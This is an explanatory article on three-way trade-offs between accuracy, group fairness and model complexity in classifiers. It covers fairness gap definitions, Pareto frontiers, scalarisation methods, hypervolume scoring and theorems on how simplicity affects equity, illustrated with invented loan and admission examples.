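# Trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and model complexity, and how to map them

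## What a three-way frontier is and how its objectives are measured

A classifier is a rule that uses recorded features to sort cases into classes, such as loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters, or patients into those who need a scan and those who do not. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use such rules, and computers now learn most of them from past records. People responsible for a classifier usually judge it by how often it is wrong, how equally it treats groups such as men and women, and how complex it is.

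Often no single classifier is the most accurate, the fairest and the simplest. A rule with more terms can fit the data more closely, while a rule that must treat two groups alike may fit less closely. The standard way to show the possible compromises is a frontier, the set of models for which any improvement on one objective means a loss on another. It is also called the Pareto frontier or Pareto front, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, although Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, note that Francis Edgeworth described the idea earlier. Researchers have long drawn frontiers of accuracy against complexity for neural networks and decision trees. Frontiers of accuracy against fairness are more recent, and a three-way frontier combines the two.

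### Error and the fairness gap

Error here means the share of cases a model misclassifies. A model with error 0.25 has accuracy 0.75, and a "point" of error is one percentage point.

Fairness takes more care, because researchers have proposed many definitions. The ones that recur in work on frontiers compare rates between groups. Write Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay), Ŷ for the model's prediction and A for the applicant's group, 0 or 1. Demographic parity is the older condition; Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the other two. Each demands equal rates, and the fairness gap measures how far a model falls short:

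- Demographic parity, or statistical parity, demands equal rates of positive predictions. The gap is |P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=1)|.
- Equal opportunity demands equal true positive rates, meaning equal approval rates among people who would repay. The gap is |P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=1)|.
- Equalized odds demands equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. It therefore involves two differences: the one just given, and the same expression with Y=0 in place of Y=1.

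An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. A bank's model assesses 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. In the first group, 60 applicants would repay and 40 would default. The model approves 54 of those who would repay and 8 of those who would default. In the second group, 40 would repay and 60 would default, and the model approves 32 and 12 of them respectively. It misclassifies 34 of the 200 applicants, an error rate of 0.17. The groups' approval rates are 62% and 44%, so the demographic parity gap is 0.18. Among applicants who would repay, the approval rates are 90% and 80%, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.10. Among those who would default, both approval rates are 20%, so there is no gap.

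To plot equalized odds on a single axis, an analyst has to combine its two differences. Taking the larger gives 0.10 here. *FairBalance* (2021), a paper on preparing training data so that models satisfy equalized odds, uses their average, which would be 0.05, and also reports the equal opportunity difference. The second number is needed because, if the differences are signed, +0.10 in one rate and −0.10 in the other average to zero even though the model violates both halves of the condition.

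The choice of fairness measure also limits which points a frontier can reach. A perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, has no gap in equal opportunity or equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues count as a strong argument for their criteria. The same predictor fails demographic parity wherever outcome rates differ between groups. In the bank's case, it would approve 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Equalizing those rates would mean misjudging at least 20 of the 200 applicants, so with zero gap, error cannot fall below 0.10 however large the model.

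Hardt and colleagues add that demographic parity lets a lender accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. But their own criteria depend on recorded outcomes, and Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, point out that these records may contain the biases of the people who collected them. If they do, a model's agreement with the records is weak evidence that it is fair.

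A gap of zero, by contrast, is always achievable, because a model that rejects everyone treats the groups alike on all of these measures. The informative question is therefore how much achieving parity increases error.

Two variations matter when comparing studies. Some authors use ratios instead of differences, as in the "80% rule" in US legal writing, which tests whether one group's rate is at most 0.8 times the other's. Approval rates of 4% and 2% differ by 0.02, but one is half the other, so a model can look fair on the difference and unfair on the ratio. The number of gaps also grows quickly with more than two groups. Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning*, use one fairness objective for each pair of groups, which makes three for three groups and ten for five. Plotting only the largest gap keeps the chart to a single fairness axis.

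These gaps are all hard to minimise directly because they change in jumps. A small change in a model's coefficients may flip no predictions or several at once. Liu and Vicente therefore train with a smooth substitute for the demographic parity gap, the squared covariance between group membership and the model's score before the cut-off. Zero covariance is necessary for independence but does not guarantee it. Anyone who trains on a substitute has to measure the finished model's real gap before putting it on a frontier.

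### Complexity, and why size is only a proxy

Complexity is measured by counting parts of a model, and the parts counted depend on the kind of model. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, and its usual measure is the number of nodes, which includes both questions and end points. A full tree with one question before each prediction has 3 nodes, one with two questions has 7, and one with three has 15. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features, the measure is the number of non-zero coefficients. Billa et al. (2026) use these two counts in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*.

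Researchers usually measure a neural network's complexity by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For any type of model, they can count the features it uses. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, describes an experiment that varied complexity by changing the number of features. It also describes theoretical work that counts the cells into which a model divides the possible inputs. Researchers who study small decision trees also use decision complexity, the number of parameters that a single prediction requires.

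These counts cannot be converted into one another. Seven nodes and seven coefficients take different amounts of effort to understand, so Billa et al. compare interpretability only within a family of models. A complexity limit k is meaningful only if the analyst specifies the model family and the unit being counted.

Even within a model family, two networks with a thousand non-zero weights each need not be equally complex. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of language models in which most weights are zero, notes that the information needed to specify which weights are non-zero grows with the number of non-zero weights and also, logarithmically, with the total number of weights.

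Researchers may limit a model's size to save memory or computing time, but in the fairness literature size is mostly a rough proxy for interpretability. Ferry and colleagues observe that trees and rule lists "of reasonable size" are considered interpretable, but that nobody has a general definition of reasonable. The study of weight-sparse transformers calls the size of a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a given task, only a proxy for interpretability. The researchers worked through the circuits for three tasks by hand to check that a person could follow them.

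Experiments with people support the proxy in one respect and undermine it in others. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model had either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden. Its predictions were the same in every condition, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

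People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely when doing so would have helped them. In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on two odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, and when they added a note pointing out the odd apartments, that disadvantage nearly disappeared.

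*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) tested which of two rules people find more convincing. Across nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people, it found no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas people leaned towards longer ones. The paper distinguishes comprehensibility, defined by how few mistakes a person makes when applying the model, from plausibility, the readiness to accept the model as an explanation. For example, a model that always predicts the most common class is fully comprehensible, but hardly anyone finds it plausible.

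The two sets of results are consistent. A small model is easier to work through by hand, which is useful to an auditor, but being small does not by itself make people trust a model or help them catch errors. Most of this evidence comes from lay participants recruited online, and specialists may behave differently. The complexity axis of a frontier is best read literally, as a count of parts.

### Dominance and the frontier

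Each model has three coordinates (error, fairness gap and size), and lower is better on all of them. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every coordinate and strictly better on at least one. The frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates.

An invented example with nine decision trees will serve for the rest of the definitions.

| Size (nodes) | Models, as (error, gap) |
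|---|---|
| 3 | (0.30, 0.10), (0.34, 0.02) |
| 7 | (0.25, 0.14), (0.27, 0.05), (0.31, 0.02) |
| 15 | (0.22, 0.16), (0.24, 0.05), (0.25, 0.02), (0.27, 0.06) |

The last model, (0.27, 0.06) with 15 nodes, is not on the frontier because (0.24, 0.05) has lower error and a smaller gap at the same size. The 7-node model (0.27, 0.05) also beats it, with the same error, a smaller gap and fewer nodes. The other eight models form the three-way frontier. A two-way frontier of error and gap would include only three models, all with 15 nodes. It would exclude the 7-node model (0.25, 0.14) because the 15-node model (0.25, 0.02) has the same error and a smaller gap. But for anyone who can accept no more than 7 nodes, that 7-node model has the lowest error available.

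### The lowest attainable error and the cost of fairness

Let δ be the fairness tolerance, the largest gap allowed, and k the complexity limit, the largest size allowed. The lowest attainable error is

E*(δ,k) = the minimum error over all models with gap ≤ δ and size ≤ k.

Setting δ = ∞ removes the fairness requirement. The cost of fairness is the error that the tolerance adds while the complexity limit stays fixed:

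C(δ,k) = E*(δ,k) − E*(∞,k).

For the nine trees the values are as follows.

| k | E*(∞,k) | E*(0.05,k) | E*(0.02,k) | C(0.05,k) | C(0.02,k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The error falls from top to bottom in each of the three E* columns. It cannot rise, because every model that meets a strict pair of limits also meets a looser pair. Loosening δ or k therefore never removes a candidate, and the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. Ferry and colleagues report the same reasoning in reverse, noting that requiring interpretability shrinks the set of admissible models, so it can only lower training accuracy or leave it unchanged.

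The argument holds only for the true minimum, with error and gap measured on the same data that the search uses. The curve can rise with k if the search misses the best model, or if error and gap are measured on fresh data, where a large model may do worse because it has fitted the noise in its training records.

The error added by the fairness constraint, C, can rise or fall as k grows, because it is the difference between two quantities that both fall. At a tolerance of 0.05, C drops from 4 points at 3 nodes to 2 at 7 nodes, and is still 2 at 15. At 0.02, it rises from 4 to 6 and then falls to 3. It rises because the best unconstrained error improves by 5 points between 3 and 7 nodes, while the best error at δ = 0.02 improves by only 3. Between 7 and 15 nodes the improvements are 3 and 6 points, so C shrinks. With k fixed, C can only fall or stay level as δ loosens, because E*(∞,k) does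 not change. Whether fairness adds more error to simple models or to complex ones has to be determined from data, since the definitions don't imply either.

The cost of simplicity, which some papers call the price of interpretability, is the error added by tightening the complexity limit while keeping the fairness tolerance fixed. Without a fairness requirement, going from 15 nodes to 3 raises the error by 8 percentage points, from 0.22 to 0.30. At δ = 0.05, the same change raises it by 10 points, from 0.24 to 0.34.

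How much of an increase in error is attributed to fairness and how much to simplicity depends on which is imposed first. The fair 3-node tree has an error of 0.34 and the unrestricted 15-node tree has an error of 0.22, a difference of 12 points. An analyst who simplifies first and then imposes fairness will attribute 8 points to simplicity and 4 to fairness. One who imposes fairness first will attribute 2 points to fairness and 10 to simplicity. Both are right, so any report of how much fairness increases error needs to include the complexity limit used.

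The price of fairness also needs a scale. Kamani and colleagues define it as the drop in accuracy divided by the best accuracy achieved without regard to fairness. On that scale, the 3-node accuracy loss at δ = 0.05 is 0.04 out of 0.70, or 5.7%.

### Three ways to trace a frontier

An analyst can compare every pair among nine models, but real model families contain far too many for that. The usual approach is to combine the objectives into one, solve that problem, then change the settings and solve again. For any such scheme, Emmerich and Deutz suggest testing whether its solutions always lie on the frontier and whether every point on the frontier can be reached with some choice of settings.

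The simplest scheme, the **weighted sum**, gives each objective a weight and minimises the total. It passes the first test if every weight is positive, because any solution that dominated the chosen one would have a lower total. Much fairness software works this way, whether or not its makers describe it that way. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, observe that the familiar method of minimising error + λ × unfairness is a weighted sum with λ as the weight.

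It fails the second test. Suppose three models of equal size have these values, again as (error, gap): (0.25, 0.14), (0.30, 0.08) and (0.31, 0.02). None dominates another. Their weighted totals are 0.25 + 0.14λ, 0.30 + 0.08λ and 0.31 + 0.02λ. The middle model beats the first only if λ exceeds 0.05/0.06, about 0.83, and beats the third only if λ is below 0.01/0.06, about 0.17. No λ meets both conditions, so the solution switches directly from the first model to the third as λ rises through 0.5, and an analyst would not find the middle one however many weights they tried.

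The middle model lies above the straight line joining its neighbours. At a gap of 0.08, the model's error is 0.30, while the error on the line is 0.28. Minimising a weighted sum can reach only the parts of a frontier that bulge towards the origin.

A fair reply to this objection is that the lender can randomise. Tossing a coin for each applicant to decide between the first and third models would give an expected error of 0.28 and a gap no larger than 0.08, because the groups' rates average out too. This mixture has a lower error than the middle model and no larger a gap, so it dominates that model, and randomisation can supply anything the weighted sum missed. The reply works only where a random element in decisions about people is acceptable and model size does not matter, since the lender now has to keep and explain two models.

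On a three-way frontier the problem is harder to avoid, because size comes in whole steps and the frontier need not be convex. Among the nine trees, three have a gap of 0.02, with errors of 0.34, 0.31 and 0.25 at sizes 3, 7 and 15. The 7-node tree lies exactly on the line between the other two, so a weighted sum can at best score it equal to them. If its error were 0.312, it would still be on the frontier, but a weighted sum would not select it under any set of weights.

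The **constraint method**, often called the epsilon-constraint method, keeps error as the only objective and turns the other two into limits, minimising error subject to gap ≤ δ and size ≤ k. The minimum error is E*(δ,k) by definition, so the analyst can read both costs directly from the output. The method also finds the middle model above, for any δ from 0.08 up to just below 0.14. A regulator can understand the limits, which is seldom true of a weight.

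When two models tie for the lowest error within the limits, the solver may return the one with the larger gap, which the other dominates. A second pass prevents this by holding the error at its minimum while reducing the gap and the size.

Emmerich and Deutz also mention that it is difficult to choose a sensible range of limits before knowing where the frontier lies. Liu and Vicente met a practical version of this problem when they ran an existing constraint method with evenly spaced limits on synthetic data and on the Adult Income dataset, which is widely used to test fairness methods. They discarded between 70% and 80% of the resulting points because those points were dominated. This was probably partly because the method limits the covariance substitute rather than the gap itself.

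The **weighted Tchebycheff method** starts from the ideal point, which combines the best value that any model reaches on each objective. Usually no single model attains it. The analyst multiplies each candidate's shortfall from the ideal on each objective by a weight, then chooses the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In symbols, the method minimises max λᵢ|fᵢ − zᵢ|, where λᵢ is the weight on objective i, fᵢ is the model's value and zᵢ is the ideal value.

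For the three models above, the ideal point is (0.25, 0.02). The shortfalls in error and gap are (0, 0.12) for the first model, (0.05, 0.06) for the middle one and (0.06, 0) for the third. With a weight of 6 on error and 5 on the gap, each model's largest weighted shortfall is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.36 respectively. The middle model ranks best because its value is the smallest.

Every point on a frontier is the solution for some weights, whatever the frontier's shape. The method can still return a dominated model when candidates tie on their worst shortfall. Emmerich and Deutz describe a standard fix, which adds a very small multiple of the plain sum of the objectives. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) break ties in a separate step, choosing the policy with the lowest plain sum among those with the smallest worst shortfall. They study policies such as insurance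 pricing. They apply the method to two kinds of unfairness, in the decisions and in the consequences, and then choose the most valuable of the non-dominated policies.

Before choosing weights, the analyst must bring the objectives to a common scale, because errors and gaps are fractions while sizes can be in the millions. Wei and Niethammer, who use the Tchebycheff method to train neural networks, rescale each objective by its smallest and largest values from preliminary runs. They also warn that evenly spaced weights tend to produce clusters of models with empty stretches between them, and they space their own weights evenly on a logarithmic scale.

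The schemes combine well for a three-way frontier. The analyst often sets model size directly, as a maximum depth or number of units, so it is natural to treat size as a limit and use the constraint or Tchebycheff method to trace error against the fairness gap at each size.

### Scoring a whole frontier with hypervolume

Two algorithms run on the same data will usually return different sets of models, and neither set is necessarily better throughout. To rank the sets, researchers often compute a single number for each, called its hypervolume. They first choose a reference point that is worse than every model of interest. The box between a model and this point contains the combinations of objective values that the model matches or beats. The hypervolume is the total area (for two objectives) or volume (for three) that the set's boxes cover, counting overlaps once.

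With the three models from the previous example and the reference point (0.40, 0.20), the area divides into three strips. Only the first model covers errors from 0.25 to 0.30, where the height is 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06 and the area is 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.0030. From 0.30 to 0.31, the second model raises the height to 0.12 and adds 0.0012. From 0.31 to 0.40, the third model raises it to 0.18 and adds 0.0162. The total area is 0.0204.

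Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, attribute the measure's popularity to a property that only hypervolume-based scores are known to have. If every model in one set is matched or beaten by a model in another, and the sets differ in what they dominate, the better set always has the larger hypervolume. Dominated models add nothing to a set's hypervolume. A larger hypervolume does not prove that one set is better everywhere.

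The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the reference point. Suppose one algorithm returns only (0.25, 0.14) and another only (0.31, 0.02). Measured from (0.40, 0.20), the first scores 0.0090 and the second 0.0162. Moving the reference point to (0.40, 0.50) changes the scores to 0.0540 and 0.0432, which reverses the ranking even though the models are the same. A distant reference point on the gap axis favors low error, because differences in gap become small relative to the distance from the reference point. A reference point that is too close can exclude a model entirely. Measured from (0.30, 0.20), the second model lies outside the region and scores zero.

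A common rule places the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the frontier. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) adds a tenth of the range on each axis, which gives (0.316, 0.152) for the three models. Removing the middle model reduces the area by 0.0006 with either reference point, but that is 3% of the total measured from (0.40, 0.20) and 28% of the much smaller total measured from the closer point. Hypervolumes from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same reference point and scales. The choice of scale matters most for model size, because switching from raw parameter counts to their logarithms can change which set has the larger hypervolume.

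*A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) compares two systems for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, and which one ranks higher depends on the score used. It evaluates them on accuracy and on equalized odds gaps for race and for gender, using 3,300 retinal images. The first system had a slightly higher hypervolume, 0.75 to 0.73. The second had more non-dominated models, a marginally more even spread of them, and a higher value on the paper's combined score, 0.37 to 0.30.

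## What theory says about limits on complexity

Theory is most complete for models of unlimited complexity. Without the complexity limit k, the lowest error that any rule can reach at fairness tolerance δ is E*(δ,∞), the benchmark for every smaller class of models. Fewer results describe what is lost by limiting complexity, and most of them concern one kind of simplicity, in which a model treats different people as if they were the same.

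The examples that follow all use an invented population of 200 applicants, half from an advantaged group and half from a disadvantaged one. Applicants with the same features have the same chance of success (repaying a loan, for example), whichever group they belong to.

| Chance of success | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
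| 0.1 | 10 | 55 | 0.18 |

### The frontier with unlimited complexity

The most accurate rule uses a single cut-off, approving every applicant whose chance of success, p, is above 0.5, because approving an applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − p and rejecting them is a mistake with probability p. Here the rule approves 70 advantaged applicants and 25 disadvantaged ones, with an error of 0.18 and a demographic parity gap of 0.45.

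A fairness tolerance changes the cut-off for each group but not the form of the rule. If a rule approves some members of a group while rejecting others in the same group with better chances, swapping them lowers the expected number of mistakes without changing the group's approval rate or, therefore, the gap. Such a rule is not on the frontier. The only rules that can't be improved this way are thresholds on p, one for each group.

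For equal opportunity, the swap has to weight applicants by their probability of success, p, because the number of approved applicants who succeed must stay fixed. A lender might withdraw approval from 100 applicants with p = 0.6 and give it to 80 from the same group with p = 0.75. On average, 60 people in each set will repay, so the true positive rate stays the same, but the expected number of approved defaulters falls from 40 to 20.

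Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove the result for any single fairness score that depends only on the average benefit to each group. They consider every possible decision rule, including randomised ones. Earlier proofs covered only exact parity, but mapping a frontier also requires finding the best rule at each level of tolerated unfairness.

For demographic parity the thresholds have an explicit formula, which Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, take from earlier work and write in log-odds. In terms of probabilities, the threshold is

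1/2 + t/(2s) for the group with the higher approval rate, and 1/2 − t/(2s) for the other,

where s is the group's share of the population. Setting t = 0 gives the most accurate rule, and the analyst raises t only until the gap has fallen to δ. If one group makes up 80% of the population and the other 20%, t = 0.08 puts their thresholds at 0.55 and 0.30. The smaller group's threshold moves four times as far because each decision about one of its members shifts its approval rate four times as much.

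The number t is also the rate at which error rises as the gap closes. Among the 200 applicants both shares are one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t. At t = 0.1 the lower threshold is 0.4, and approving the 20 disadvantaged applicants at that threshold cuts the gap from 0.45 to 0.25 while error rises from 0.18 to 0.20. At t = 0.2 the upper threshold is 0.7, and rejecting 25 of the 30 advantaged applicants at that threshold closes the gap and raises error to 0.25. Each point of gap closed adds 0.1 points of error in the first step and 0.2 in the second, so reaching parity adds 7 points in total.

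Rejecting 25 out of 30 identical applicants requires a lottery. The formula assumes that chances vary smoothly across the population, in which case the thresholds alone are enough.

An analyst can also trace the frontier without a formula, by listing possible thresholds for each group, computing error and gap for every pair, and discarding the dominated pairs. If each type of applicant is approved or rejected as a whole, each group here has five different thresholds, which gives 25 pairs. Five are left, written as (error, gap): (0.18, 0.45), (0.20, 0.25), (0.24, 0.15), (0.26, 0.05) and (0.48, 0). The last one approves everybody. For a synthetic population, Wilms and Heitz used 1,000 thresholds per group and tried each as a minimum and as a maximum, which made four million rules.

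They included maximums because some fairness scores require them. One of their examples could describe a treatment that helps patients who have a disease and harms those who do not, with fairness measured as the difference in average benefit between two groups. For gaps below 0.18, the frontier consists of rules that treat members of one group only if their chance of having the disease is *below* a cut-off. These rules narrow the gap by withholding treatment from the people in the better-off group who are most likely to need it, so being on the frontier is not evidence that a rule is acceptable. The swaps above show that demographic parity and equal opportunity do not lead to maximum cut-offs.

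No limited class of models can go beyond this frontier with the same features, whatever the training method. Better features would move the frontier. The theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not extend to equalized odds, which involves two gaps.

Wilms and Heitz used the boundary to examine Liu and Vicente's training algorithm on the Adult Income data. They estimated each person's probability with a logistic regression trained on 5,000 records, then tried 100 × 100 pairs of group thresholds on 40,222 others. The resulting frontier dominated the algorithm's. The thresholds used group membership and the algorithm did not, but this cannot explain all of the difference, because both groups have the same threshold at the most accurate point. The algorithm lost accuracy there because its cut-off was not sharp. At a gap of 0.05, its decisions amounted to different thresholds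 for the two groups, again not sharp, even though it had no access to group membership. This frontier is only an estimate of the outer boundary, since the probabilities came from a logistic regression.

### Simplicity as merging people into cells

Group thresholds add only two numbers to a model. An optimal rule's complexity comes from p, which may depend on every feature at once, so simplifying the rule means replacing p with a coarser function. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study how this affects an institution that admits a fixed fraction of its applicants.

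Each applicant has a feature vector x, a group (A for advantaged, D for disadvantaged) and a value f(x), which depends on the features but not on the group. A simplified score sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. The institution admits whole cells from the highest score down and chooses at random within the last one. *Efficiency* is the average true value of the people admitted. *Equity* is the share of them who come from group D.

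A score counts as simple if each cell fixes some features and leaves the rest open, as in "has a degree, no previous default, anything else". The leaves of a decision tree have this form, and so do the cells of any score that uses only a few features. At least one cell must also contain applicants of different value, because otherwise the score simplifies nothing.

The theorem needs a precise notion of disadvantage. Write μ(x,A) for the share of the population that has features x and belongs to group A, and likewise for D. The condition is:

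if f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x,A)/μ(x,D) > μ(x′,A)/μ(x′,D).

The ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants must rise with each step up in value. The invented population meets this condition, because its ratios are 0.18, 1, 2 and 4.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume that different sets of applicants never have the same average value by coincidence. The invented numbers break this assumption, because the 40 advantaged applicants at 1.0 and the 40 applicants of both groups at 0.4 together average exactly 0.7, the value of another type. Shifting each value by a tiny random amount removes such coincidences without changing any of the figures here at the precision given.

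One score *strictly improves* another if it is at least as good on efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and better on both at some rate. The first theorem is that every simple score can be strictly improved.

Suppose the institution drops a feature that separates the applicants worth 1.0 from those worth 0.7. The merged cell holds 95 people, 25 of them disadvantaged, with an average value of 0.858. The institution then takes the 10 disadvantaged applicants worth 1.0 out of the cell and ranks them first.

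| Number admitted | Simple score: mean value, share from D | Improved score: mean value, share from D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.858, 26% | 1.000, 100% |
| 50 | 0.858, 26% | 0.873, 34% |
| 95 | 0.858, 26% | 0.858, 26% |

The improved score is ahead on both counts at every rate below 95 admissions. From there on, both scores admit the same people.

### Why the improvement always exists

The proof uses the same method to improve any simple score. It starts with a cell that contains both groups and mixes applicants of different value. The cell doesn't specify group membership, so every type in it, including the most valuable, appears in both groups. The proof then ranks a small share of the most valuable type's disadvantaged applicants (group D) separately. Their value is above the cell's average, so they move up in the ranking, and admitting them sooner raises both measures.

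The sliver has to be small so that the rest of the cell keeps its place in the ranking. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case, in a slightly wider class of scores, where the rule can be improved only by moving part of a type, not all of it. The improved rule may therefore have to use a lottery to separate applicants who have identical features and belong to the same group.

The harder case is a score in which every cell that mixes values contains only one group. The sliver then has to come from a comparison between cells, and the proof shows that there is a type whose advantaged members receive a strictly higher score than its disadvantaged members. This step uses the disadvantage condition, which implies that for any collection of two or more types, the average value is higher among the advantaged.

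Imagine regrouping the disadvantaged applicants into the same cells as the advantaged ones. Their overall average cannot change, so at least one type must score no higher in its real cell than in its imagined one. The imagined cell in turn averages less than the matching advantaged cell. (Cells that hold a single type need a little extra care.)

The repair for that type depends on its true value. If the value is at or above both scores, a small fraction of the disadvantaged members moves forward. If it is at or below both, a small fraction of the advantaged members moves back. If it is between them, a small fraction of each group goes into a new cell of its own.

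A difference in averages alone would not be enough. In an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, advantaged applicants average 0.1816 and disadvantaged applicants 0.174. A score that uses group membership and one of two features puts disadvantaged applicants ahead at both levels of that feature, by 0.825 to 0.72 at one level and 0.05 to 0.047 at the other. No other score strictly improves on it. The example shows Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two groups reverses once a third variable is held fixed. The stronger condition rules out this reversal. How far the condition can be weakened remains an open question.

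### The incentive to use group membership

The second theorem concerns scores that ignore group membership. If such a score puts applicants of different value in the same cell, splitting its cells by group raises efficiency and lowers equity.

Before the merger, an institution that cared only about efficiency had no reason to consider group membership, because an applicant worth 0.7 was worth the same in either group. After the merger, the advantaged members of the top cell average 0.871 and the disadvantaged members 0.820, because a larger share of the advantaged are worth 1.0. With 50 places, ranking the advantaged first now raises mean value from 0.858 to 0.871 and reduces the disadvantaged share from 26% to zero.

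A stronger version of the effect appears when an institution can check only one fact about each applicant. Suppose applicants are productive if they have at least two of three qualifications. Advantaged applicants have each qualification with probability 0.9, and disadvantaged applicants with probability 0.1. The groups are equally large, and the institution admits half of all applicants. If it selects on one qualification, 91.0% of those admitted are productive, compared with 97.2% if it admits the advantaged group. In this example, which follows a construction by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, the most efficient one-variable rule is therefore to admit by group, even though group has no effect of its own on productivity.

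They see an analogue in "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records. A large field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks grew after such policies took effect. One possible reading is that employers who lost this information used race to guess at it. The experiment supports the mechanism when information about individuals is missing, which is the kind of simplification the theorem describes, but it did not test decision trees or any other machine-learned model.

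### How far the theorem reaches

This model always counts a larger share of those admitted from the disadvantaged group as more equitable, even beyond parity. With 10 places, the simple score admits on average 2.6% of the disadvantaged group and 7.4% of the advantaged group, a demographic parity gap of about 5 points. The improved score admits 10% of the disadvantaged group and none of the advantaged group, which widens that gap to 10 points and the equal opportunity gap from about 3 points to 29. With 50 places, the improved score narrows the demographic parity gap from 24 points to 16. Whether a "more equitable" score is also closer to parity therefore depends on the admission rate. Ferry and colleagues write that the result makes simplicity fundamentally inconsistent with statistical fairness notions, but the theorem does not establish this.

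*Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Agarwal, 2021) replaces equity with a weighted sum of the wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances in each group. Mistakes that hurt the disadvantaged group count at least as much as those that hurt the advantaged group. Fairness amounts to accuracy when the weights are equal, and becomes an extreme form of affirmative action when mistakes that hurt the advantaged group have zero weight.

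On this measure, too, every non-trivial simplification that ignores group membership can be improved in accuracy and fairness at once. Agarwal's theorem does not require the disadvantage condition. It requires only that the features already capture everything that matters for success, that both groups appear in every type, and that no averages coincide. The condition can be dropped because the sliver argument in the proof above never used it for a cell that contains both groups. The extension makes the result apply to many more populations, but the result is still not about gaps. Agarwal's theorem also covers the case with 10 places.

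The improved rule may also have to sort people by group, as it must in the invented case. Of the two merged types, the one worth 1.0 is 20% disadvantaged and the one worth 0.7 is 33% disadvantaged, so any group-blind rule that favours the better type lowers the disadvantaged share. Ranking all applicants by true value gives a mean of 1.0 at 50 admissions and a disadvantaged share of 20%, compared with 26% under the simple score. Replacing the simple model with the most accurate complex one would make this institution less equitable by the theorem's measure. The theorem guarantees that some more complex rule improves both mean value and equity, but ordinary training may not produce that rule.

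Kleinberg and Mullainathan deliberately allow the use of group membership. Institutions already consider some kinds of disadvantage, such as where an applicant grew up, and where the law forbids using a characteristic, the analysis helps to show what is lost by forbidding it. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it does not help a lender who is not allowed to use the variable.

The theorem also guarantees only that the gain is greater than zero at some admission rate, because the proof moves a sliver as small as it needs to be. It does not cover linear models, one of the two model families most often called interpretable, because they do not merge people into cells and the scores they assign need not equal the average value of the people who receive them. Whether a similar result holds for linear models is an open question.

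A simple model that is worse on both efficiency and equity can still belong on a three-way frontier, where size is the third criterion. In the example, the improved score has four cells, one more than the simple score.

### Errors that a class of models cannot avoid

A different kind of limit starts from error alone. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, considers a subgroup on which even the best possible rule makes some mistakes, because the outcomes are partly random given the features. Let m be the lowest error any rule can reach on the subgroup, q the subgroup's share of the population, and R the error rate outside the subgroup divided by the error rate inside it. Error parity means R = 1. Any rule then satisfies

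overall error ≥ R·m if R ≤ 1, and overall error ≥ R·m·(1 − q) if R > 1.

The proof starts from the overall error, q·e + (1 − q)·R·e, where e is the subgroup's error and is at least m. For R ≤ 1, this sum is at least R·e. For R > 1, Than drops the first term. Keeping both terms gives overall error ≥ m·[q + (1 − q)·R], a bound that is never weaker and has no jump at parity.

Exact error parity forces overall error up to at least m, because the subgroup's error cannot fall below its floor and everyone else's must rise to match it. Irreducible error creates this conflict only when the groups' floors differ, so Than's conclusion that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair" does not follow when the groups are equally hard to predict. Among the 200 applicants, for example, the most accurate rule makes 18 expected mistakes per 100 people in each group, so it has perfect error parity with no loss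 of accuracy.

The theorem on limited model classes has the same inequality and proof, but m is the lowest error that any model *in the class* can reach on the subgroup. Suppose this minimum is 0.30 for a class of simple models and 0.10 for a richer class. Under exact error parity, overall error is then at least 0.30 in the simple class and at least 0.10 in the richer one. More data would not lower the simple class's minimum, because it comes from the form of the models.

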